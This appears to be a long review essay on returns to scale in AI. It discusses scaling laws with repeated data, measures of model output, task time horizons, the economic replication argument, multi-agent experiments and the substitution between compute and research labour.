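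Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put the limit much lower. They compared training on repeated data with training on fresh data for models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five passes at ordinary training lengths, and after about ten when the model had processed 300 tokens per parameter.

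For 500 million unique tokens, the fitted formula gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Reaching that point takes about 40 times the compute of a balanced single pass, and any further compute raises the loss. For a billion unique tokens, the lowest loss is at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes. Doubling the data therefore lets the developer use nearly four times as much compute before the loss starts to rise. This is close to the relationship for fresh data, where compute grows with the square of the data.

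These results are hard to reconcile with those of Lovelace and colleagues, whose model with 2.2 billion parameters was still improving with extra compute on the same number of unique tokens. The two groups used different text and training methods. Lovelace and colleagues' model also processed less than one token per parameter, while Chai and Xiong fitted their formula to runs with at least five tokens per parameter. Both groups find that the amount of unique data limits how much compute is useful, but they disagree widely about where that limit is.

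### Better ways to use a fixed data set

Part of the limit comes from the training method. Lovelace and colleagues found that their overfitting penalty fell by about 70% with stronger *weight decay*, which pulls parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorising.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of data. With ordinary methods, the lowest loss was 3.75. Making more passes over the data eventually made the models worse, and so did adding parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the number of passes for each.

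With weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength, larger models became better again. The loss followed

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The floor is now 3.43. By this formula the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of it, so almost all the benefit of further parameters has gone.

The next improvement came from using the compute to train an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. As more models of 300 million parameters each were added, the loss approached a floor of 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for large ensembles. Letting both the number of models and their size grow without limit lowered the floor to 3.17. According to Kim and colleagues, ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to reach that loss.

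The figure of 5.17 depends on extrapolating several fitted curves to infinity, each building on the last. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as ordinary training on 3.75 times as much data. When they repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the advantage over ordinary training stayed at about five times. Better training thus acts like multiplying the data by a fixed factor. It lowers the floor at every data size, but going below the new floor takes more data or another improvement in method.

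### Whether extra compute can make a model worse

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, build a best model size into the law itself. They first define a quantity $h$ that measures how far a model falls short:

$$h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of training examples the model has processed, counting repeats, and $D$ is the number of unique ones. The first term represents too small a model, the second too little training, and the third overfitting. The loss is

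$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

With unlimited training on fixed data, the second term vanishes. A larger model then reduces the first term but increases the third, so the loss is lowest at a finite size, where it is still above $E$. As the data grow, the best size increases and the lowest loss falls toward $E$. In an experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size appeared to be about 250,000 parameters. The formula gave the best predictions in 16 of 18 tests on runs with more compute or more data than those used to fit it.

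Bryant and Liu's finite best model size may reflect a fixed training recipe rather than the data. They fit their constants to one recipe at a time, including its weight decay, whereas Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay for each model size. That adjustment is the most likely to prevent overfitting, so it may explain why Kim's models kept improving as they grew, which seems to contradict a finite best size.

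A developer with too many chips can always leave some switched off, which is another reason not to take the rising loss too literally. At worst, the loss stops falling as compute grows. Under the Chinchilla law, acquiring another chip always helps a little, even with fixed data, but under a law with a finite best size, there is an amount of compute beyond which another chip doesn't help at all in training that kind of model.

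### When the data grow as well

A developer who can also acquire data faces no such floor, since the data term keeps shrinking, but text accumulates slowly. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute spent on pre-training grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. To keep data in balance with compute, the training text would have to double every year. Over ten years, compute would grow about a millionfold and the required text about a thousandfold, but the web would grow by only about a third.

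The gap doesn't limit training until a developer has used most of the suitable text. After that, a method that makes data go 5.17 times as far would be enough for about two and a half years of balanced growth. Synthetic text may provide more.

Even with unlimited fresh text, the developer faces diminishing returns to compute. Along the balanced path in the refit, the reducible loss is proportional to $C^{-0.18}$, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute and seven times the data. The exponents in *Skaling* imply that each tenfold increase removes only 15% to 21%.

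The irreducible term $E$ would remain too, though its size is uncertain. The refit raised it from 1.69 to 1.82. On the larger set of runs in *Skaling*, the estimate was 0.45 with the Chinchilla law and 0.03 with the new formula, although both fitted the same measurements closely. Videau and colleagues don't take the second figure to mean that loss can fall almost to zero. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data are consistent with either a high floor or a low one that the loss approaches more slowly.

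## How the measure of output changes the answer

Tablets are a natural unit for measuring a tablet factory's output, because two tablets are worth about twice as much as one. Doubling a model's parameters and data lowers its loss, but loss has no such natural unit, so whether the model's output has doubled depends on how we convert loss into output.

### The same models on different scales

In the Chinchilla law with equal exponents, multiplying parameters and data by a factor $t$ multiplies the reducible loss $R$ by $t^{-\alpha}$:

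$$A(tN)^{-\alpha} + B(tD)^{-\alpha} = t^{-\alpha}R.$$

The table applies this, with α = 0.34, to a model whose reducible loss starts at 1.

| Parameters and data multiplied by | Compute multiplied by | $R$ | $1/R$ | $R^{-1/\alpha}$ | $R^{-2/\alpha}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.62 | 1.60 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.49 | 2.03 | 8 | 64 |

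The loss falls by less with each doubling. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) measures quality as $1/R$ in its analysis of the Chinchilla law. On that measure, returns to scale are decreasing, since doubling both inputs raises quality by only 27%. Returns are constant if quality is measured as $R^{-1/\alpha}$ and increasing if it is measured as $R^{-2/\alpha}$. Every column covers the same models and ranks them in the same order.

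The elasticity of substitution σ is $1/(1+\alpha)$ in every column, because rescaling output leaves it unchanged.

A change of scale cannot remove the ceiling that comes from fixed data either. On the scale $R^{-1/\alpha}$, for example, that ceiling is $B^{-1/\alpha}D$. Adding compute alone therefore runs into a ceiling on all these measures, but the returns to adding both inputs depend on the measure, which has to be chosen according to what the output is for.

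### Loss and the lead of the largest models

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* measures output by loss. *Meek Models* compares a developer who always spends \$1,000 on training with one who starts at \$1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which multiplies the compute a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which make that compute go 2.8 times as far. The loss is

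$$L = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155},$$

where $C$ is effective compute (arithmetic operations, adjusted for better algorithms), and \$1,000 initially buys about $10^{20}$ operations.

With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years the larger budget is about 340,000 times the smaller one, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09. The gap shrinks because both losses approach the same floor of 1.7. A shortage of data does not contribute, because the formula assumes that each developer balances parameters and data. If output is measured by $1/R$ instead, the leader's output is 7.2 times the other's after ten years, and the ratio keeps growing.

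In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out which measures show a vanishing lead. The lead vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, because both developers eventually get close to that limit. If a measure has no limit and grows fairly regularly, the lead vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than $\log\log C$. To see why, suppose the two developers' compute $C$ grows as $a^t$ and $b^t$. Taking the logarithm gives $t\log a$ and $t\log b$, which keep moving apart. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference.

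A small change in the measure can determine whether the lead closes or grows. Accuracy on a benchmark cannot exceed 100%, so the lead closes. But if one counts the nines in the accuracy (90%, 99%, 99.9%), the count rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and the lead grows forever. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's code at fixed intervals and wants a higher success rate within each interval, and will eventually see almost no difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the AI to complete the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and will continue to see a difference.

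These results concern the very long run. In the \$1,000 example, the gap in loss after ten years is still over 40% of its peak. *Meek Models* also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this, because larger developers gain more from efficiency improvements if those improvements work better at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough training compute to use them.

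*Meek Models* allows for some exceptions. Its argument may not apply to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. In a contest, a tiny difference in performance can also decide who wins, so the developer with more compute might keep extending its lead.

### The length of task completed

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that one error ruins the task. The model then completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ gives

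$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An AI with an accuracy of 90% per step has even odds of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the length is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. The last improvement is less than one percentage point, but it makes the task ten times as long. When errors are rare, the length is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length, which, unlike accuracy, has no upper limit.

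That doesn't mean returns to scale are increasing. If the error rate per step is proportional to $R$, task length is roughly proportional to $1/R$, so doubling both parameters and data makes tasks only 27% longer. The exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues discuss is over time, and compute also grew exponentially during that period.

To test how many turns models could stay accurate, the researchers gave each one a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models, with 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. Yet even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains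 from size did not seem to be shrinking, but with at most four sizes per model family, the researchers did not fit a scaling law.

Inserting mistakes into a model's earlier answers caused it to make more mistakes later, so its errors were not independent. This happened in larger models too, but not in models trained to reason before answering. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, while large models answering without reasoning completed no more than about six. Using a similar amount of compute to generate parallel answers and take a majority vote helped only slightly.

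METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures AI agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk of failure per minute is constant, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. He later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

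How the risk of failure changes during a task affects how much a better model gains. Suppose an agent gets through $t$ minutes without failing with probability $e^{-ct^{\kappa}}$, so the risk falls during the task if κ is below 1. Halving the risk throughout multiplies the time horizon by $2^{1/\kappa}$, which is 2.7 if κ is 0.7, 2 if κ is 1 and 1.4 if κ is 2.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves cannot establish whether risk falls with time. If each task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others, the pooled curve will still look as though risk falls. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five leading models in an older release of METR's data, they suggest that the average risk does not fall, but this depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR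 obtained the human working times.

### Time horizons and the growth of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how time horizons respond to compute. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve with experimental compute. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. In the model, these constant rates imply that the horizon is a power of effective compute, and that halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve the growth rate of the horizon.

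With algorithms unchanged, the horizon grows in proportion to training compute raised to an estimated power of 0.454. Quadrupling compute, which is enough to double both parameters and data, therefore makes the horizon about 1.9 times as long. On this measure, returns to scaling parameters and data together are only slightly below constant.

An appendix adds researchers to the model, with rough estimates of how much researchers and experimental compute each contribute to algorithms at OpenAI. Those estimates imply the following long-run effects:

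| What doubles | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.37 |
| Training and experimental compute | 1.51 |
| All compute and the number of researchers | 1.85 |

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the horizon is a power of compute by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single exponent fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the gains levelled off for the largest models. One reason may be that all the Llama models were trained on the same text, so the larger ones had more compute but no more data. Adjusting for this imbalance raised the share of variation explained from 91% to 95%, and a formula with a declining exponent explained 97%. This is weak evidence for either a fixed or a declining exponent, because it covers only two families and many of the horizons were inferred from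 benchmark scores.

If compute growth slows after about 2028, as OpenAI projects, AI would become able to do week-long tasks two years later than the earlier trend implies under the constant exponent, and seven years later under the declining one. Both forecasts assume that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute.

A steeply rising time horizon may overstate the gain in ability. METR's paper notes that an AI with an infinite time horizon could complete tasks of any length but would not be arbitrarily capable.

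### Economic value

Sinha and colleagues note that employers often pay people for their time, so an AI's economic value may depend on how long a task it can complete. Hao and Merrill instead start from customers who each need a certain minimum quality before they will pay. The highest price that a developer can charge is then proportional to

$$f(q) = \frac{1-q^{-\gamma}}{\gamma},$$

where $q$ is quality and γ describes how customers' requirements are distributed. If γ is positive, the price has an upper limit however good the model becomes. As γ approaches zero, the price rises with the logarithm of quality, and at γ = −1 it rises linearly.

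If quality is $1/R$, doubling both parameters and data eventually raises the price by only about 27% even in the linear case, although training costs four times as much. Returns to parameters and data would be constant only if the price rose roughly with the cube of quality (γ of about −3). Hao and Merrill rule out values below −1 because economists usually assume diminishing returns to quality, but they concede that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might choose such a value. The model's decreasing returns in economic value are therefore partly assumed.

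The quantity sold also matters. Hao and Merrill consider a monopolist whose price falls as it sells more text. If the unit price is \$10 minus \$1 for every unit sold, two units bring in \$16 and four bring in \$24. Doubling chips, energy and everything else might double the text produced from two units to four, but revenue would rise by only half. A small seller in a large market would not face this problem, because its sales would hardly affect the price.

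### The chance of reaching a goal

An AI might also use its resources to make repeated attempts at a single goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose that one bundle of inputs pays for ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success.

| Bundles | Attempts | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
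|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 98.5% |
| 8 | 80 | 8 | 99.98% |

Returns to scale are constant for attempts and expected successes, but the chance of at least one success levels off as it approaches 100%. An AI that needs only one success therefore gains little from the last four bundles, while an AI that values every success equally gains the same amount from every bundle. Returns are also constant if output is measured by the number of nines in the chance of at least one success (90%, 99%, 99.9%), because about 22 more attempts cut the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

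The flattening also depends on how hard the goal is. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand attempts have about a 0.1% chance of at least one success, and two thousand have about 0.2%. Returns are then almost constant until the number of attempts approaches a million.

Using the inputs to improve the AI, rather than to make more attempts, can give increasing returns at first. For a task that requires 1,000 independent steps, increasing accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step raises the chance of success from 0.004% to 37%. The next tenfold cut in errors raises it to 90%, and the one after that to 99%.

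Extra attempts help less if they tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts overall. If it has an even chance on every task, ten attempts at a task will almost certainly include a success. If it instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, ten attempts are no better than one. METR's data lie between these cases. Zhao cites a finding that agents either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. If an agent always fails on a task, using more chips and energy to rerun it would not help, but a better model or a different method might.

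## Copying a whole operation: the argument for constant returns

Someone who owns a plant that works can expand by building the same plant again. Economists call the reasoning behind this the replication argument, and it is the main reason to expect constant returns to scale. It runs as follows:

1. A working plant turns certain rival inputs into a certain output, using a certain design.
2. Its owner can obtain a second, identical set of all those rival inputs.
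3. The second plant can use the same design, because the design is nonrival.
4. Neither plant makes the other less productive.
5. The second plant's output counts for as much as the first plant's.

Therefore doubling the rival inputs at least doubles output. The owner can always use the extra inputs to build an identical plant, and output may more than double if the owner finds a better use for them.

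Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, spelled out the role of the design in a 1990 paper. Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains it with a laboratory that makes a new antibiotic. Let $A$ stand for the knowledge the laboratory uses and $X$ for its rival inputs, such as chemists, equipment and rare ingredients. If $t$ identical laboratories each make as many doses as the first, then

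$$F(A, tX) = t\,F(A, X).$$

The factor $t$ multiplies $X$ but not $A$, because the antibiotic only has to be invented once. If knowledge grows as well, output grows by more than a factor of $t$. The formula applies even if the ingredients are extremely scarce, because it describes what a producer could make with twice as much of everything, not whether the producer can get that much.

### Inputs left out of the copy

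Miles Kimball, in *There Is No Such Thing as Decreasing Returns to Scale*, credits the argument to the economist Tjalling Koopmans and applies it without exception. If output seems to less than double when all inputs are doubled, Kimball concludes that the owner has organised the larger operation badly or has forgotten to double something, such as land or the manager's time.

The argument for constant returns is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be attributed to an input that wasn't copied. One of Kimball's readers suggested treating planets as the last input. A complete copy of the Earth would surely produce as much as the original, but a producer can't easily acquire another planet. Adding inputs to the list makes the argument harder to refute but less useful to a producer who has to acquire all of them.

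For a data centre, the list might include a site beside a hydroelectric dam as well as chips and cooling equipment. If the second site has less reliable power, it isn't a copy of the first. A unique dataset is a less obvious case. The file is nonrival, so a second data centre can run a model trained on it without another dataset. But if the operation's output is better models, repeating the same training on the same data in the second data centre only produces a model equivalent to the one the owner already has.

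Management is harder to copy. Jensen (2013), in *An Endogenously Derived AK-model of Economic Growth*, cites an old explanation for decreasing returns, which is that an organisation's complexity may grow faster than its number of managers, even if it hires them in proportion to everything else. Ten people who all talk to one another form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Kimball's answer is to keep the two groups of ten apart, which leaves only 90 pairs. Franchise chains do something similar by giving each branch its own owner. This works as long as the groups don't need to communicate much.

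Another of Kimball's readers objected that workers differ. A firm with ten vacancies and thirty applicants hires the ten who suit it best, so the next ten will suit it less well. The same reader accepted that computer servers don't have this problem. AI workers wouldn't have it either, because a second copy of a model's weights is exactly as capable as the first.

### Plants come in whole numbers

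The argument applies only to whole-number multiples of a plant. A producer with enough inputs for one and a half plants can't necessarily build half a plant that works equally well. Jensen (2014), in *Replication and Returns to Scale in Production*, shows that replication alone therefore doesn't give the smooth constant-returns function that economists usually assume. Such a function does arise if a plant's efficiency varies smoothly with how intensively it runs, reaching a peak, and producers maximise profit. They then add plants as output grows and keep each one close to its peak, where small departures reduce efficiency very little.

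In the simplest version of the worked example in Jensen's 2013 paper, a plant with $k$ units of input produces $\ln k$. Output per unit of input is highest at about 2.72 units, where the plant produces 1. The table shows the most that a whole number of plants can produce, and how far this falls short of output proportional to input.

| Total input | Best number of plants | Output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
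| 2.72 | 1 | 1.00 | none |
| 4.00 | 1 or 2 | 1.39 | 5.8% |
| 5.44 | 2 | 2.00 | none |
| 6.75 | 2 or 3 | 2.43 | 2.0% |
| 28.5 | 10 or 11 | 10.48 | 0.1% |

Having to add whole plants hardly matters once there are ten, but it can mislead a producer who has only one. As input grows from 2.72 to 4 units, the extra output per unit of added input falls from 0.37 to 0.25, then jumps to 0.50 when the second plant opens. A producer who considers only the next small addition might stop before opening the second plant. Jensen finds something similar for whole economies. Under imperfect competition, a small economy can stop growing while a larger but otherwise identical one continues.

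An AI that serves customers can expand in fairly small steps, each adding a group of chips large enough to run the model. If its output comes from training runs that fill a data centre, the steps are much larger.

Real industries fit constant returns only roughly. Basu and Fernald (1995) estimated constant or slightly decreasing returns for a typical broad industry in the United States. They found the decreasing returns puzzling, because firms in such industries should earn larger profits than they do. Lipsey (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, denies that constant returns describe production, even for firms that duplicate identical plants. In his view, geometry and physical laws make almost any equipment more or less efficient when its size changes. Firms that can replicate may then have increasing returns over an indefinite range, except for short stretches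 where costs rise. On this view, replication gives a rough minimum for what a larger operation can produce.

### Separate customers and shared problems

The replication argument applies almost unchanged to ten copies of a model that serve separate customers. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so ten copies with ten times the chips and power answer ten times as many questions as one.

The argument for constant returns doesn't cover ten copies working on one problem, because a second copy of the same solution is worth nothing. Kimball notes that replication covers only identical items, whereas a software company needs to write the code for each program only once. With ten times the staff and equipment, the company should be able to write ten comparable games in the time it used to take to write one, but not necessarily one game in a tenth of the time. An AI with ten times the resources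 could likewise run ten research projects at once, but it gains ten times as much only if it has ten equally valuable projects.

Agents working on the same problem may also repeat one another's work. Suppose there are 100 equally promising approaches and each agent picks one at random. On average, ten agents try 9.6 different approaches, a hundred agents try 63, and a thousand try practically all 100. If a coordinator assigned the approaches, a hundred agents could try all 100, but 900 of the thousand agents would still have nothing new to try.

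Models of research often summarise such losses as a *parallelization penalty*. Progress over a given period is proportional to

$$\text{effort}^{\lambda},$$

where λ is below one if parallel work is partly wasted. The table gives the resulting increase in progress.

| Effort multiplied by | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
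| 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort gives tenfold progress, so the average agent contributes a tenth as much as before. Giving every agent its full share of chips, power and data doesn't remove this loss, which comes from needing new results.

Treating λ as constant is a simplification. In the example with random choices, λ is effectively 0.98 for the increase from one agent to ten, 0.82 from ten to a hundred, and 0.20 from a hundred to a thousand. A λ estimated from small teams could therefore be far too high for large ones.

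### Experiments with groups of agents

Several recent experiments vary the number of AI *agents*, language models that work through a task in many steps and often use tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The single agent and the team received the same total computation, so the experiment tested whether dividing a fixed amount of computation among several agents improves performance, not how much performance would improve with more computation.

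On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, different agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations while a coordinator combined their findings, and the success rate rose from 35% with a single agent to 63% with a team. In a crafting game where each step depends on the one before, the success rate fell from 57% with a single agent to 17% with a team whose agents did not communicate.

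Larger teams also needed far more turns of reasoning and response. The fitted formula for the number of turns is

$$2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns. However, the formula comes from averages over teams with different structures, so it mixes the effect of size with the effect of organisation. In a separate test with one to nine agents, teams built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the gains for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro faded sooner.

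Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the statistical effect behind this threshold no longer held once Kim and colleagues corrected for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

Other experiments let total computation grow with the number of agents. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model take turns in a discussion that every copy read in full, so the number of tokens processed grew with the square of the number of agents. Small models did worse in groups, while larger ones often improved at first and then declined as more agents were added.

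To check whether long transcripts caused the decline, Li and colleagues padded all discussions to the same length. In algebra, one model still scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But the test was small, with 17 questions per subject and three runs, so the drop from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in building software, where the number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose.

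Such a decline doesn't refute the replication argument, because the experiments put every additional agent into the same discussion. Kimball's advice about separate groups is meant to avoid that arrangement. Someone with sixteen agents can instead run two separate teams of eight, and the second team should do as well as the first on a task of its own.

Better organisation can make larger groups worthwhile even on a single task. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents posted findings to a shared store and searched it. Each search favoured messages that other agents had built on and returned only a few, so agents didn't have to read more as the group grew. With a small model, going from one agent to sixteen raised success from 38% to 65% on a web research benchmark and from 24% to 56% on mathematical proofs. On a set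 of software repairs, the gains stopped after eight agents.

The same researchers also ran groups of agents that never communicated. This is close to *repeated sampling*, in which a system tries the same task many times. Larger groups did better here too, but token use roughly doubled each time the number of agents doubled, because the agents repeated one another's searches. Eight of these agents completed 80% of the software repairs using 28.3 million tokens per task, while four agents with the shared store did equally well using 15.3 million.

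One task in this study has a countable output. Qi and colleagues planted 20 contradictions in each collection of software documents and had the agents look for them. Groups using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 found an average of 2.1 with one agent and 11.5 with eight, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8. Groups using the small model found 0.8 with one agent and 5.9 with sixteen, for a λ of about 0.7. Token use grew more slowly than the number of agents, so λ would be higher if effort were measured in computation rather than agents.

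These values probably overstate how much research would gain from a larger group. Qi and colleagues designed the task to reward sharing information, and searching a large collection is easy to divide. The scoring also did not penalize false reports, so a larger group could gain by submitting more guesses.

Identical copies may be a poor choice for such groups. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared groups of two to sixteen agents with the same total number of model calls. Identical agents showed diminishing returns, and mixed groups did better. Kim and colleagues found less benefit from mixing, which can bring in weaker models as well as different ideas. In a small test on web research, mixed teams under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model.

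### Whether AI firms escape the costs of coordination

Human firms struggle to replicate themselves because no one can copy their people's skills and working relationships. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI firms would not have this limitation. An AI firm could copy its best engineer, including skills nobody has written down, or an entire team that works well together.

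Patel expects management to change even more. A human chief executive learns about a large company through summaries, whereas an AI executive could run as many copies of itself as it had chips for. The copies could review every piece of code and answer every customer, and a central model could absorb what they learned. They could also exchange their internal representations without translating them into words. Patel is only 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

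In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a conversation with Patel, Erdil adds that an owner could train AI workers to want what the firm wants, so the firm would lose less to employees pursuing their own interests. The essay itself notes that the same problem would get worse between AI managers and outside shareholders, because the managers would know far more. Hitzig (2025) also argues that AI makes central control more feasible, because it can process more information and record knowledge that used to exist only in the heads of people on the spot.

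But Besiroglu points out in the same conversation that a larger economy is also more complex, so the need to process information grows along with the ability to do so. Patel's example is Apple, which could perhaps plan the economy of the ancient city of Uruk but couldn't plan today's world economy. So easier communication may not reduce the share of work spent on coordination. The agent experiments can't settle this because their agents communicated in text, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing internal representations might change their results.

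Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI to speed up its own development, but with losses that grow as developers add more agents. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, but few researchers can make good use of thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of three hundred tasks a day. Lambert expects AI models to have the same problem when they direct other agents. The agents are also so similar that they draw on the same range of solutions, and the judgement of the best researchers and the time needed for experiments would ultimately limit progress. He compares this to Amdahl's law in computing: if one-tenth of a job can't be divided, adding workers can never make it more than ten times as fast.

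Human supervision is in short supply because it isn't copied with the AIs, but an AI that could choose good tasks for itself would remove this shortage. The similarity of the agents is harder to fix. Exact copying makes a second AI workforce as capable as the first, but it also makes its researchers likely to have the same ideas. Lambert doesn't estimate how much work would be repeated, though Qi and colleagues' results suggest that agents can avoid some repetition by seeing what others have done.

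Patel expects AI firms to train specialised versions of their models. But each version needs additional training, and because it is no longer an exact copy, the replication argument doesn't imply that it will be as productive as the original.

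## How far compute, labour, data and energy can replace one another

Copying a whole operation takes a second set of every rival input. An owner who can get more chips but no more researchers, data or electricity can still expand if chips can partly replace the missing inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Researchers have studied substitution between experimental compute and research labour the most.

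### Researchers and experiments at four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory gets its research done as cheaply as it can, the CES function implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

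where $K$ is experimental compute, $H$ the number of employees, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of a unit of compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the laboratory uses more of it per employee, and σ is the slope of that relationship. Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation to 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, with a separate constant for each laboratory.

The slope was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. A laboratory with too few chips could compensate by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully.

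Whitfill and Wu then replaced $K$ with the number of "frontier experiments", which is proportional to $K/T$, where $T$ is the compute used for training. They did this because researchers may have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, in which case each experiment needs more compute every year as the largest models grow. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for the stamping machine and its operator. If σ is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more frontier experiments.

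The same events can give both answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, while training compute and experimental compute both grow 1,000-fold and headcount grows tenfold. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. But a frontier experiment now uses 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The number of these experiments per employee has fallen only tenfold in response to that 100-fold rise in price, so σ is 0.5.

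The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments reveal what works in large models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a crux of the debate. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Small experiments could therefore understate its value. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency.

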